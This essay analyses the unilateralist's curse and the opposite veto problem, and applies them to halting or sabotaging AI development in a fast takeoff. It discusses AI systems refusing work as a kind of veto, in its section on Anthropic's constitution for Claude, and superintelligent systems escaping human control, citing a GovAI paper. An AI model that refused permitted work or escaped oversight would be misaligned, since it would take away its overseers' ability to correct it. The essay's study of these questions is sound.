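# When deference and vetoes block a warranted intervention in a fast AI takeoff

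## Two opposite ways for a well-meaning group to err

The unilateralist's curse is a bias in group decisions that arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone. The step is taken too often, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. The veto problem is the opposite error. When any one actor can block a step, it is taken too rarely, because the actor with the most pessimistic estimate decides. Honest disagreement among capable people with the same goals is enough to cause either error.

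People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence often cite the curse as a reason for restraint. They advise anyone tempted to do something drastic to suspect their own judgment if everyone else with the same option has declined it. The objection is that people tend to apply this advice only to the optimist who acts alone, and forget that a lone pessimist, or a mere lack of agreement, can stop something the group badly needed to do.

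An intervention here is a contested step that some actors think would prevent great harm, such as halting an AI project. A well-meaning group can err by carrying out an intervention that does more harm than good (wrongful action) or by failing to carry out one that would have done more good than harm (wrongful inaction). Weighing the two errors gets much harder in a fast takeoff, when AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it within days, weeks or months, because a group that wrongly holds back may not get to try again.

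### The lone nation and the giantess

The standard account is Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which describes a hypothetical world where any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Each nation weighs the benefits and costs for itself. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits are larger and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree. The nineteen refusals make no difference because any one nation can act alone.

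Their clearest real case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have released them in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two from England to hunt, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a Norse myth. After the god Baldr dies, Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release him if all things, alive and dead, shed a tear for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, Þökk, and her refusal alone is enough to keep Baldr in the underworld.

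China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are in the giantess's position on the United Nations Security Council, because each can veto any resolution that isn't procedural. Some of their vetoes plainly serve national interests, so a theory about well-meaning actors doesn't cover them. Others may reflect real disagreement about the common good. The United States, for instance, defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

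### How the error arises

In the model behind these stories, N actors are considering the same intervention. Nobody knows its true value, V*, which is positive if the intervention would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each actor favours the intervention if their estimate is above zero.

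Take a harmful intervention, so V* is negative. An actor misjudges it when the error is big enough to push the estimate above zero, which means an error larger than −V*. The chance of that is 1 − F(−V*), so each actor gets it right with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N actors get it right with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. If any one of them is free to go ahead, then:

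chance of wrongful action = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the harm is as large as the typical error. One actor alone would wrongly go ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four, 57.8% with five, and 96.8% with twenty, the number of nations in the aerosol example. If the intervention were twice as harmful, a single nation would misjudge it only 2.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty would do so would still be 36.9%.

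*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that, in general, the chance of wrongful action approaches certainty as the number of agents, N, grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the intervention is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

Auction theorists call this pattern the winner's curse. Whoever wins an auction has probably overpaid, because the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate. This happens even if no bidder is biased. If errors follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of five people overestimates by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.87. The average estimate gets more accurate as the group grows, so a larger group makes wiser decisions if it acts on the average but more reckless ones if it acts on the highest estimate.

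### The same model with the sign reversed

Suppose the same five actors, prone to the same errors, are judging a good intervention with a true value of +1, and all five must now consent to it. Each actor has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the intervention harmful, and so an 84.1% chance of consenting. The probability that all five consent is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42.2%. In the other 57.8% of cases, at least one actor blocks the intervention.

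This is the same 57.8% as before. A footnote to the working paper gives the chance that at least one actor misjudges a good intervention as 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N. When errors are equally likely in either direction, this equals the chance that at least one actor misjudges an equally bad intervention, so the two figures match. The decision rule determines whether one such misjudgment is enough to cause a bad intervention or to block a good one.

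| Rule among five actors | Harmful intervention (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good intervention (V* = +1) fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| All must consent | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Bostrom and colleagues concentrate on harmful interventions, and the second row of the table shows why. When any actor may intervene alone, a good intervention fails only if all five err on the side of caution, which happens about once in ten thousand times. If every actor has a veto instead, wrongful inaction becomes the common error and wrongful action almost disappears. Majority voting keeps both errors uncommon because at least three of the five actors have to make the same mistake.

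The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because they assume independent errors, and people who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If all five actors shared a single error, they would behave like one actor, and every figure in the table would become 15.9%. Real groups fall somewhere in between. The percentages also depend heavily on the size of V*. Five veto holders would block an intervention worth +3 less than 1% of the time, but they would block one worth +0.5 about 84% of the time. So vetoes are mostly a problem for interventions that are good but not obviously good, which include most of the drastic AI proposals that people debate.

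### Who noticed the mirror image

Bostrom and colleagues use the name "unilateralist's curse" for cases like Baldr's as well, calling them formally equivalent to the original, "with merely the sign reversed". Their remedy, the principle of conformity, therefore asks people to become less ready to block alone as well as less ready to act alone. They also say that they will sometimes mention only acting alone, for ease of exposition. Using separate names for the two errors makes blocking alone harder to overlook.

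Economists had worked out the underlying mathematics decades earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways for two fallible people to screen projects. In a "polyarchy" either person can approve a project, while in a "hierarchy" both must. If each person approves a good project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². If each person approves 84.1% of good projects and 15.9% of bad ones, as above, the polyarchy accepts 97.5% of good projects but also 29.2% of bad ones. The hierarchy accepts only 2.5% of bad projects but rejects 29.2% of good ones. Which does better depends on how common good projects are, how accurate the screeners are and how bad each kind of mistake is, so the model does not favour caution as such.

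Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, made the same point about speech, in response to people on the forum LessWrong who cited the curse as a reason to suppress risky writing. A heckler's veto is the power of one objector to silence a speaker. An author who publishes against everyone's advice may be the outlier, but so may a reviewer who suppresses a post that all the other reviewers think is fine.

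The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) calls the reverse error the "bureaucrat's curse", crediting Nick Beckstead in a footnote. It occurs when everyone has a veto over everyone else and each follows their own best guess, so the most pessimistic person determines what happens. MacAskill describes it in *EA and the current funding situation*, which is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

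MacAskill had also seen something close to it in a setting where nobody held a formal veto. People would circulate a plan for feedback, one person would object strongly, and going ahead would then feel irresponsible, even when they should have gone ahead. This is one person's impression of one community, and MacAskill gives no count of good projects lost this way. But it shows how a norm against acting alone can turn any strong objection into a veto without anyone deciding that it should be one.

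### What counts as doing nothing

So far "action" has meant changing something and "inaction" has meant leaving it alone. This distinction only works if everyone agrees on what happens by default, and the default is part of the rules.

Political scientists have studied this as the reversion rule, which is what happens if a group fails to reach a decision. Arild Underdal claimed in 1980 that where states can act only by agreement, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. The outcome is much the same as in the veto problem, although Underdal's states pursue their own interests. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) shows that this outcome depends on the starting point.

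Their best example is the economic sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Before the vote, any permanent member could have prevented the sanctions. Once they were in place, lifting them took at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them going. Under the same voting rule and with the same members, the decision now depended on the permanent member that most favored sanctions instead of the one that least favored them.

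In general, a right to veto an action is a right to impose the outcome of not taking it, and whether a veto looks like restraint depends on what that outcome is.

In AI development, the same decision can be described as either error. Imagine five companies that are each building a powerful system, and suppose a halt works only if all five stop. If the intervention is the halt, a company that continues is blocking something that needed everyone. If the intervention is building the system, the same company is acting alone on the most optimistic estimate. If a halt is worth +1, and each company continues whenever it judges the halt to be harmful, the chance that at least one continues is 57.8% under either description. "Don't act alone" could therefore mean "don't build while the others hold back" or "don't stop while the others build", and the model doesn't determine which reading is right.

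Changing the default can shift power to different people even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose a project may run only while five regulators all approve of it. One worried regulator can then stop the project, and anyone who wants to continue has to persuade the most pessimistic of the five. So anyone arguing about whether groups are too cautious about AI has to specify what the groups are being cautious about. People who fear a catastrophe from AI and people who fear a heavy-handed response to it can both complain about a veto, and both can be right because they are talking about different defaults.

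A veto also matters less when others can get the same result by another route. In 1998 Underdal added the qualification that only parties whose participation is indispensable hold a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States repudiated it. Reluctant parties also sometimes give way. In the 1980s the British government was the least ambitious party in negotiations over a European directive on emissions from large combustion plants. After the other governments compensated its allies, it stood alone and chose to make concessions.

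Sah and Stiglitz also analyse organisations in which any of several separate decision units can approve a project, and their formula can be used to estimate how much a second route helps. Suppose there are two separate groups of five, and either can carry out the intervention if all its own members agree. A good intervention worth +1 now fails only when both groups block it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 57.8% squared, or 33.5%, while the chance that a harmful one gets through rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

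Another group can't always act in place of one that refuses. If a halt requires every leading developer to stop, for example, a single refusal blocks it. But a company that wants to publish a safety method can often do so without its competitors' approval. How serious the veto problem is for a given proposal depends a good deal on whether one developer can carry it out alone.

### When holding back cannot be undone

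Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can reverse the action. Even a reversible mistake does harm, since people waste resources undoing it and some of the damage may happen before anyone notices. Releasing rabbits is a worse mistake, because nobody could recapture them.

In ordinary life, wrongful inaction is often easier to repair than wrongful action, because a proposal that fails this year can come back next year. Suppose the five veto holders reconsider a good intervention, each time with new evidence and with errors independent of their earlier ones. The chance that they have blocked it every time is 33.5% after two attempts, 19.4% after three and 6.5% after five. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because people often repeat a mistake for the same bad reason. Still, as long as there are second chances, a group can defend leaning towards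 inaction because it can correct that mistake later.

A fast takeoff would weaken that defence. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) traces the classic definition of takeoff speed, the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of that part of the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to leave governments and other institutions time to react, and a fast one to leave very little. Current usage is looser, and in the fast view Cotra describes, AI automates its own development and becomes vastly superhuman within months. In the slow view, machines must first automate physical work such as making chips, so the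 change takes longer, but still only years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

The best current reason to take the fast view seriously is how much AI research AI systems already do. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* was published in September 2026, and its authors include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to the paper, this could compress years of progress into months or less. One danger it lists is that superintelligent systems "irreversibly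 escape human control".

Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports for Axios that the same authors call a fast takeoff far from certain. They name limits on computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. Going from 1% to 26% in five months shows that automation is moving quickly, but not that the last and hardest parts of the research will be automated at the same rate, or that progress would explode if they were.

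If an intelligence explosion did begin, the paper warns that "the window for action may close". Five veto holders who wrongly blocked a halt would then have no second attempt, and the 57.8% would be the final figure. Acting wrongly could still be as permanent as it was with the rabbits, since a botched attempt to stop a rival's project might start a war or hand the lead to someone more reckless. But the usual reason for preferring to hold back was that only wrongful action was irreversible, and that reason no longer holds if inaction can't be undone either.

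## The case for deferring to the group

Someone can accept that inaction may be irreversible in a fast takeoff and still think that individuals shouldn't act alone to prevent one. A person who is sure that a takeoff is about to start has one estimate among many, and acting on it alone risks the unilateralist's curse. The main alternative is deference, which means letting a group or institution decide what one does, whatever one privately believes. Its best-known statement is the principle of conformity.

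### What the principle requires

Bostrom and colleagues address the principle to anyone "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation", where each member of a group can carry out or block an intervention no matter what the others want. They advise each such person to become less ready to carry out or block the intervention alone, by as much as "would be expected to lift the curse", judging before anyone knows how the intervention will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the group no longer tends to carry out too many or too few interventions.

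So the principle doesn't ban acting alone. If five people could each carry out a good intervention but all had sworn never to act alone, nobody would carry it out, and that inaction would also violate the principle.

One way to comply is for each person to adjust their own threshold for acting, without consulting anyone. In the other two, the group's members either share what they know before deciding, or keep disagreeing but follow the group's decision.

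### Talking first

Sharing data and reasoning is the obvious first step, since the disagreement may disappear once everyone has seen the same evidence. In the model, if the five actors from the earlier example act on the average of their estimates, a harmful intervention worth −1 goes ahead only 1.3% of the time, and they miss a good one worth +1 just as rarely. A majority vote does slightly worse, because it counts a faint doubt as much as a strong one.

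Bostrom and colleagues see several obstacles to consulting others before acting. Talking takes time and money, and the people who could act may not know who the others are. Sometimes the dispute is over whether to disclose something at all. In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a variant that spreads through the air and must decide whether to publish. They can't consult the whole field without giving away much of the secret. An AI company that found a dangerous shortcut to more capable systems would have the same trouble asking its competitors for advice.

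Even full disclosure may not produce agreement. People often still disagree about whether a project is worth doing after they have all read the same briefing and discussed it at length, so a group that waits for consensus could wait indefinitely.

### Complying in action while disagreeing in thought

The other group method works even if nobody changes their mind. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." A person may still believe that an intervention is needed and argue for it, but leaves the decision to the group.

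Many norms could remove this bias, including silly ones. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. This would work because height has nothing to do with optimism or pessimism. But the group would have to live with the tallest person's mistakes, and few people would accept the rule. Three more serious norms follow.

Under the norm of **following existing institutions**, people should defer to laws and customs if doing so would lift the curse when everyone did it. For example, in the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused and to seek outside advice on them. The procedure had no legal force, but a journal that followed it no longer relied on its own editors' judgment alone. This norm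 is attractive because people already accept the institutions. It fails where none exist, and it can mean deferring to biased ones. National law is also a weak safeguard when an intervention has global effects, because if everyone obeys their own government, the nation that views the intervention most favourably will be the one that permits it, and the curse reappears among governments.

Those able to carry out the intervention should press for a majority vote, obey the result if the vote takes place, and encourage others to obey it. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so one extreme opinion can't swing it. Groups can also create a new procedure without voting. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held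 until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on how the research should proceed.

If people can't communicate, each should estimate how those able to act would vote, and intervene only if they expect a majority in favour. In the aerosol example, the lone nation wouldn't need to hold a vote if it knew that the other nineteen had already declined. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so their guesses would be worse than a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues still expect the norm to help if the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

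They don't claim that any of the three is best everywhere, and suggest that a group might combine them depending on which laws exist and how easily its members can communicate. All three allow action against a minority's wishes, and the imagined vote allows someone to act alone if they have good reason to think most of the others would approve.

### Why belief in a fast takeoff strengthens the case

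A belief that a takeoff is about to start is hard to check. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports on a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 at which former insiders of AI companies warned about losing control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was. The risk may still be large, but if the companies building the systems can't estimate it, honest outsiders will reach very different estimates.

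In the model, poorer evidence means bigger errors. For five actors, the table shows the effect of doubling the typical error from 1 to 2 while the harm stays at −1.

| Rule among five actors | Harmful intervention goes ahead, typical error 1 | Harmful intervention goes ahead, typical error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.8% | 84.2% |
| One actor decides for all | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 17.5% |
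| All share information and act on the average | 1.3% | 13.2% |

Every rule does worse with poorer evidence, and acting alone is still by far the worst. Deference prevents the group from acting on whichever estimate is furthest from the truth, but a majority is still wrong here about one time in six.

Many people may also hold the belief at the same time. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This belief is about danger, not takeoff speed, but it could move someone to act if they also thought time was short.

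Suppose 100 people could each take some drastic action, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so on a false alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does in a given year is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Over five years, that chance rises to 99.3%. Each person is quite careful by ordinary standards, but each would have to be about 100 times more careful to bring the group's yearly risk down to 1%.

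The 1% is only an assumption, and the 63% depends heavily on people making mistakes independently. Frightening news about AI reaches everyone at the same time, so their mistakes could coincide. Suppose one year in twenty brings a false alarm so convincing that each of the 100 people has a 20% chance of acting on it, and nobody acts in the other years. Each person's average is still 1% a year, but the chance that someone acts in a given year falls from 63% to 5%. When a false alarm does come, about twenty people act at once. Consulting the others would also help less than usual, because the same news has misled them too.

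This calculation covers only false alarms. If the alarm is true, having 100 people who might act makes it likely that someone will act in time. The case for deference therefore also requires that acting on a false alarm would do serious damage. That seems plausible, because someone who thinks everyone may die within months can justify almost anything. The most extreme example is a pivotal act, a single drastic step, usually taken with a powerful AI, meant to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Critics also object to pivotal acts for other reasons.

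At least one person may already have moved from argument to violence. Fortune (2026) reported in April that authorities accused a man of travelling from Texas to San Francisco to attack the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the criminal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". These are still allegations, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health, so the case may reveal little about how careful, well-meaning people behave. But it illustrates why a low average rate of drastic action is little comfort when many people hear the same warning.

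The belief can also lead people to speed up AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer thinks its rivals are less careful than it is and concludes that it is safest to get there first. The paper treats this as a unilateralist's curse, because each developer trusts only itself and their combined rush makes catastrophe more likely. A norm of deference would restrain both the people whose private certainty about AI could lead them to attack a project and those whose certainty could lead them to speed one up.

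### Where institutions already do the work

None of this shows that people should always defer. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the theory but argues that society usually keeps the problem under control without anyone thinking about it. For example, a single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because countries already settle such questions through long, tedious negotiations. Those negotiations exist to solve coordination problems, but they also make the parties share information and estimates.

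Institutions sometimes make it right for individuals to ignore the curse. Armstrong imagines a researcher whose software picks out a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, most new businesses may be bad bets for their founders, but a market economy benefits when people try them.

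He then names three settings where these protections are weak:

- **Tail risks**, meaning unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes. Armstrong's example is research that gives flu viruses new abilities, where a virus might escape or a terrorist might copy the method. Scientists defended the work with safety reviews designed for ordinary research. With so little data to go on, people must rely on their own models of the danger, so their estimates spread further apart.
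- **Weak regulation.** In the 1920s governments couldn't regulate pollution at all well, so nobody was in a position to catch the mistake of putting lead in petrol. Its designer should have been far more careful as a result.
- **New technology**, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A large technology company can put a product in front of so many people at once that a government may not manage to withdraw it later.

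Armstrong says that future AI, not the AI of 2016, belongs in all three groups. A drug that mistakenly seems promising still has to pass clinical trials. But if one company wrongly decides that a powerful system is safe to build, or one group wrongly decides that it must sabotage the project, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

This strengthens the case for caution about one's own judgment, but it also undermines the easiest way to defer, which is to follow existing institutions. If AI is dangerous partly because the relevant institutions are weak or missing, following the existing ones won't help much. People who want to defer will need a vote, or will have to guess how one would go.

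### Whether the principle answers the veto objection

Defenders reply that the veto objection is aimed at a rule they never proposed. The principle of conformity applies to a lone blocker as much as to a lone actor. Armstrong makes the same point in a parenthesis, saying that if any one of many actors could block a project, each should raise their estimate of its benefits. The 57.8% failure rate in the earlier example comes from a one-sided norm, "do nothing if anyone objects", and a majority vote avoids nearly all of those failures. Citing the unilateralist's curse to support a single objector against four colleagues therefore gets the principle backwards.

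This is a correct defence of the principle, but a less convincing answer to people worried about vetoes, because the benefit depends on everyone complying. If four of the five veto holders agree to follow the majority and the fifth keeps blocking whatever they personally dislike, the group misses a good intervention worth +1 about 17% of the time. That is much better than 57.8% but slightly worse than letting one person decide alone.

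A lone objector may also find it harder than a lone actor to notice that they are alone. In the informal setting MacAskill described, the objector may never hear that everyone else liked the plan, in which case they can't defer to the majority. Someone about to release aerosols or sabotage a data centre at least has an obvious reason to wonder why nobody else has done it.

The most serious gap in the voting norm is that people must obey the result only if a vote takes place. Until then, whatever was already going on continues. The microbiologists avoided this problem by suspending their risky research during more than half a year of discussion. If AI companies discussed a halt for that long without first agreeing to suspend their work, development would continue, and in a takeoff lasting months the decision might come too late. The halt would then have failed without a veto from any pessimist,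 because nobody had set up a way to decide.

The imagined vote is supposed to cover cases like this, and sometimes it would. A company that could do some good by stopping alone might correctly guess that most of its competitors would approve. But if a halt works only when every company joins, the companies still have to coordinate, however well each one guesses what the others would approve.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that if a group already has a bias against acting alone, following the principle could make that bias worse. Whether groups usually have this bias is a question about the historical record. They claim a presumption in favour of conformity, which holds when the curse is stronger than whatever counteracts it. The veto objection is therefore compatible with their principle, but it shows that people who recommend deference in a fast takeoff need to say whom to defer to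 and how quickly that body can decide.

### Who gets a vote

Limiting the vote to people who could carry out the intervention is practical because they are often easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues worry that it may give the wrong answer. Suppose three agents could act and two are in favour, but the intervention would affect millions of people and nearly all of them think it would do harm. The two-to-one vote would then be weak grounds for acting. Bostrom and colleagues consider widening the vote to everyone competent to judge the question, or to everyone the intervention would affect, and leave the choice open.

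A narrow vote can also exclude people whose judgment should count, because someone who decided long ago that an intervention was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. If the intervention is building a very powerful AI system, for example, a vote among those able to build one leaves out people who refused to work on it because they thought it too dangerous. The researcher in the report by Gold and colleagues resigned from one of the companies that could build such a system. Polling only the people still there could make support for building look stronger than it is among everyone qualified to judge.

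There is also an argument for excluding some of those able to act from the group's decision. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, four of five nations agree to accept a majority vote on cooling the planet, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, since it would influence what the others do without being bound by the result itself. Excluding it might encourage nations to comply, but wouldn't stop it from acting.

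The hardest case for the principle is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and obeyed it, he would have kept quiet, which strikes many people as the wrong result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote might have supported him, because many outsiders would have wanted the documents released.

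This avoids an awkward implication but weakens the principle. The public couldn't vote on papers it had never seen, so Ellsberg would have had to guess what people would think after reading them. Anyone planning something drastic can make the same kind of guess, and can usually think of some wider group that would approve. An employee who wants to sabotage an AI project might appeal to the public, to future generations or to everyone who understands the danger. If people choose their imaginary voters after making up their minds, the vote no longer restrains them. The principle works much better if a group decides whose votes count before a contested case arises.

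### A rule that accepts the cost of inaction

Some AI companies now require a strict form of deference from their own models. In 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model, Claude, describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. During what it calls the current phase of development, the company wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight above acting ethically. Anthropic argues that current models can do harm through mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a poor grasp of the context, so people need to be able to correct and stop them.

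Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, described its drawbacks in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking only for himself. Claude may refuse to help with something and may protest, even against Anthropic, but it may not resist when the company makes a legitimate decision to shut it down or retrain it. Some prohibitions are also absolute. For example, Claude must not build a biological weapon even if doing so would prevent a hundred worse ones. The rule is deliberately written to require wrongful inaction in such a case, so that the model doesn't decide when an exception is justified.

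Carlsmith acknowledged that refusing isn't always safe. The design assumes that Claude can always decline to act without breaking a prohibition, but an AI that suddenly stops important work can cause harm. He gave the example of a system helping to prevent the development of ten biological weapons that has to stop because the next step involves dealing with one.

He also pointed out that refusal is a form of power. If AI systems came to do most of the world's work, they might be able to shut down institutions by refusing to work. Anthropic's approach does not let Claude veto its own correction, but it does let Claude refuse to help, and that could someday amount to another kind of veto.

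OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar rule. The company's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Instead, they should follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

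A good reason to be stricter with an AI model than with a person is that a company can run many copies of the same model. Carlsmith notes that goals built into the model's character operate in all of the copies together. If those goals are faulty, the copies will tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among a thousand of them is little more reliable than the judgment of one.

But deferring to a company isn't the same as deferring to the wider group. It moves the unilateralist's curse from models to companies, much as the curse can arise among nations that each follow their own laws. Carlsmith counts three or four leading AI companies. Even if all their models obeyed perfectly, each company could still press ahead on its own optimistic estimate or refuse to join a halt that the others wanted.

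## The case that groups already hold back too much

As its inventors admitted, the principle of conformity could make matters worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act. Critics of deference think most groups are in that position.

### The test against history

Bostrom and colleagues suggest testing their principle by asking whether the world would have gone better if everyone had always followed it. They concede that the answer isn't clear. Mavericks and dissidents began a good deal of what people now call progress, often despite hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them. The 2013 working paper, but not the published version, gives the example of Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, which Bostrom and colleagues call embarrassing for their argument.

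Suppose lone actors really have done more good than harm. The working paper offers two ways to reconcile that with the principle.

One possible explanation for why defying authority has often turned out well is luck. A gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll sometimes wins, but the win doesn't make the confidence sensible. Nobody stays lucky over centuries of separate gambles, but Bostrom and colleagues answer that the gambles may not have been separate. Everyone who defied authority to pursue a new idea was in effect betting on science and innovation, so history may contain one big bet that many people joined, which could easily have succeeded by chance.

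The other explanation is that two biases cancelled out. Past scholars may have deferred far too much to authority, and the unilateralist's curse, which leads to too much unilateral action, would then have brought the overall amount closer to the right level.

Only the second explanation counts against the principle of conformity. If the mavericks were lucky, people deciding today have no reason to expect the same luck, so they should conform. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that if the unilateralist's curse was offsetting an excess of deference, removing it while the deference remains could make things worse.

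So far, errors in the five-actor model have been equally likely in either direction. Suppose instead that all five people share a habit of caution that lowers every estimate by 1, the size of the typical error. On average, a good intervention worth +1 then looks worth nothing, and a harmful one worth −1 looks twice as bad as it is.

| Rule among five over-cautious actors | Harmful intervention (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good intervention (V* = +1) fails to go ahead |
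|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| One actor decides for all | 2.3% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 0.01% | 50% |
| All must consent | Almost never | 96.9% |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, this group errs 7% of the time when anyone may act and 25% of the time when it votes. Without the shared caution, it erred about 29% of the time when anyone could act and 3% when it voted, so the caution makes voting the worse rule. But if the caution lowers estimates by only half as much, voting is better again, with an error rate of 8.9% against 14.8%.

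So the critics need to show more than that people are somewhat too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this bias has faded since the Enlightenment, at least in science, because scientists now win prizes for originality. They think the unilateralist's curse may therefore be more dangerous today than it was in Galileo's time.

### The argument that the curse is mostly good

Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues instead that many pressures still hold lone actors back. People conform by reflex. The psychologist Solomon Asch found that volunteers gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. People are also loyal to their friends and their tribe, and societies punish dissenters, sometimes with prison but more often by withholding money and promotion. Above all, working out a better way to do anything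 is hard. Hornbein expects these pressures to last as long as people do, and thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

Hornbein accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but thinks that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning lone actors are a minor part of the problem. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should explain the specific harm it would do rather than appeal to the unilateralist's curse.

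As evidence, Hornbein lists four people who did great good by acting alone: Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Schindler and Tubman are weaker examples because the principle of conformity applies to disagreements between colleagues who share the same goals but make different estimates. Schindler was saving Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman was leading people out of slavery. A commenter on Hornbein's post makes a similar point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers.

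Petrov is an odder choice, because his lone judgment favoured holding back. He was the Soviet officer who, in 1983, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction.

Semmelweis is the example that best supports this case. In 1847 he made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many physicians rejected his explanation, though they also wanted their patients to live. His experiment was cheap, he could have stopped it any day, and the results came in within weeks. It is therefore a good argument for letting people try reversible things without permission, but a much weaker one for letting them sabotage a data centre.

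Another commenter thought that unilateral action might be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technology can now do global and permanent damage. Someone else replied that every age could have said this about its inventions. Both may be right, since we would expect to see a run of survivable mistakes whether or not an unsurvivable one was coming.

### Why failures to act attract less notice

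Participants in online debates about the unilateralist's curse complain that people often reduce it to the rule "if it is disputed, do not act", which biases groups towards inaction. The rule is tolerable when the stakes are small, because settling the dispute would take more effort than the intervention justifies. But groups can also use it as an excuse not to find out who is right when the stakes are large enough to justify the effort.

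The excuse is tempting because people are rarely blamed for failing to act. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill points out that people often criticise organisations for being ineffective, but hardly ever criticise anyone for failing to found an organisation that ought to exist. He concludes that failures by omission are much less noticeable than failures by commission, and may be more likely. He thought that effective altruists were generally too cautious. The harmful projects he had heard about mostly came from people who were grabbing power or didn't care what others thought, so a norm of deference wouldn't have stopped them.

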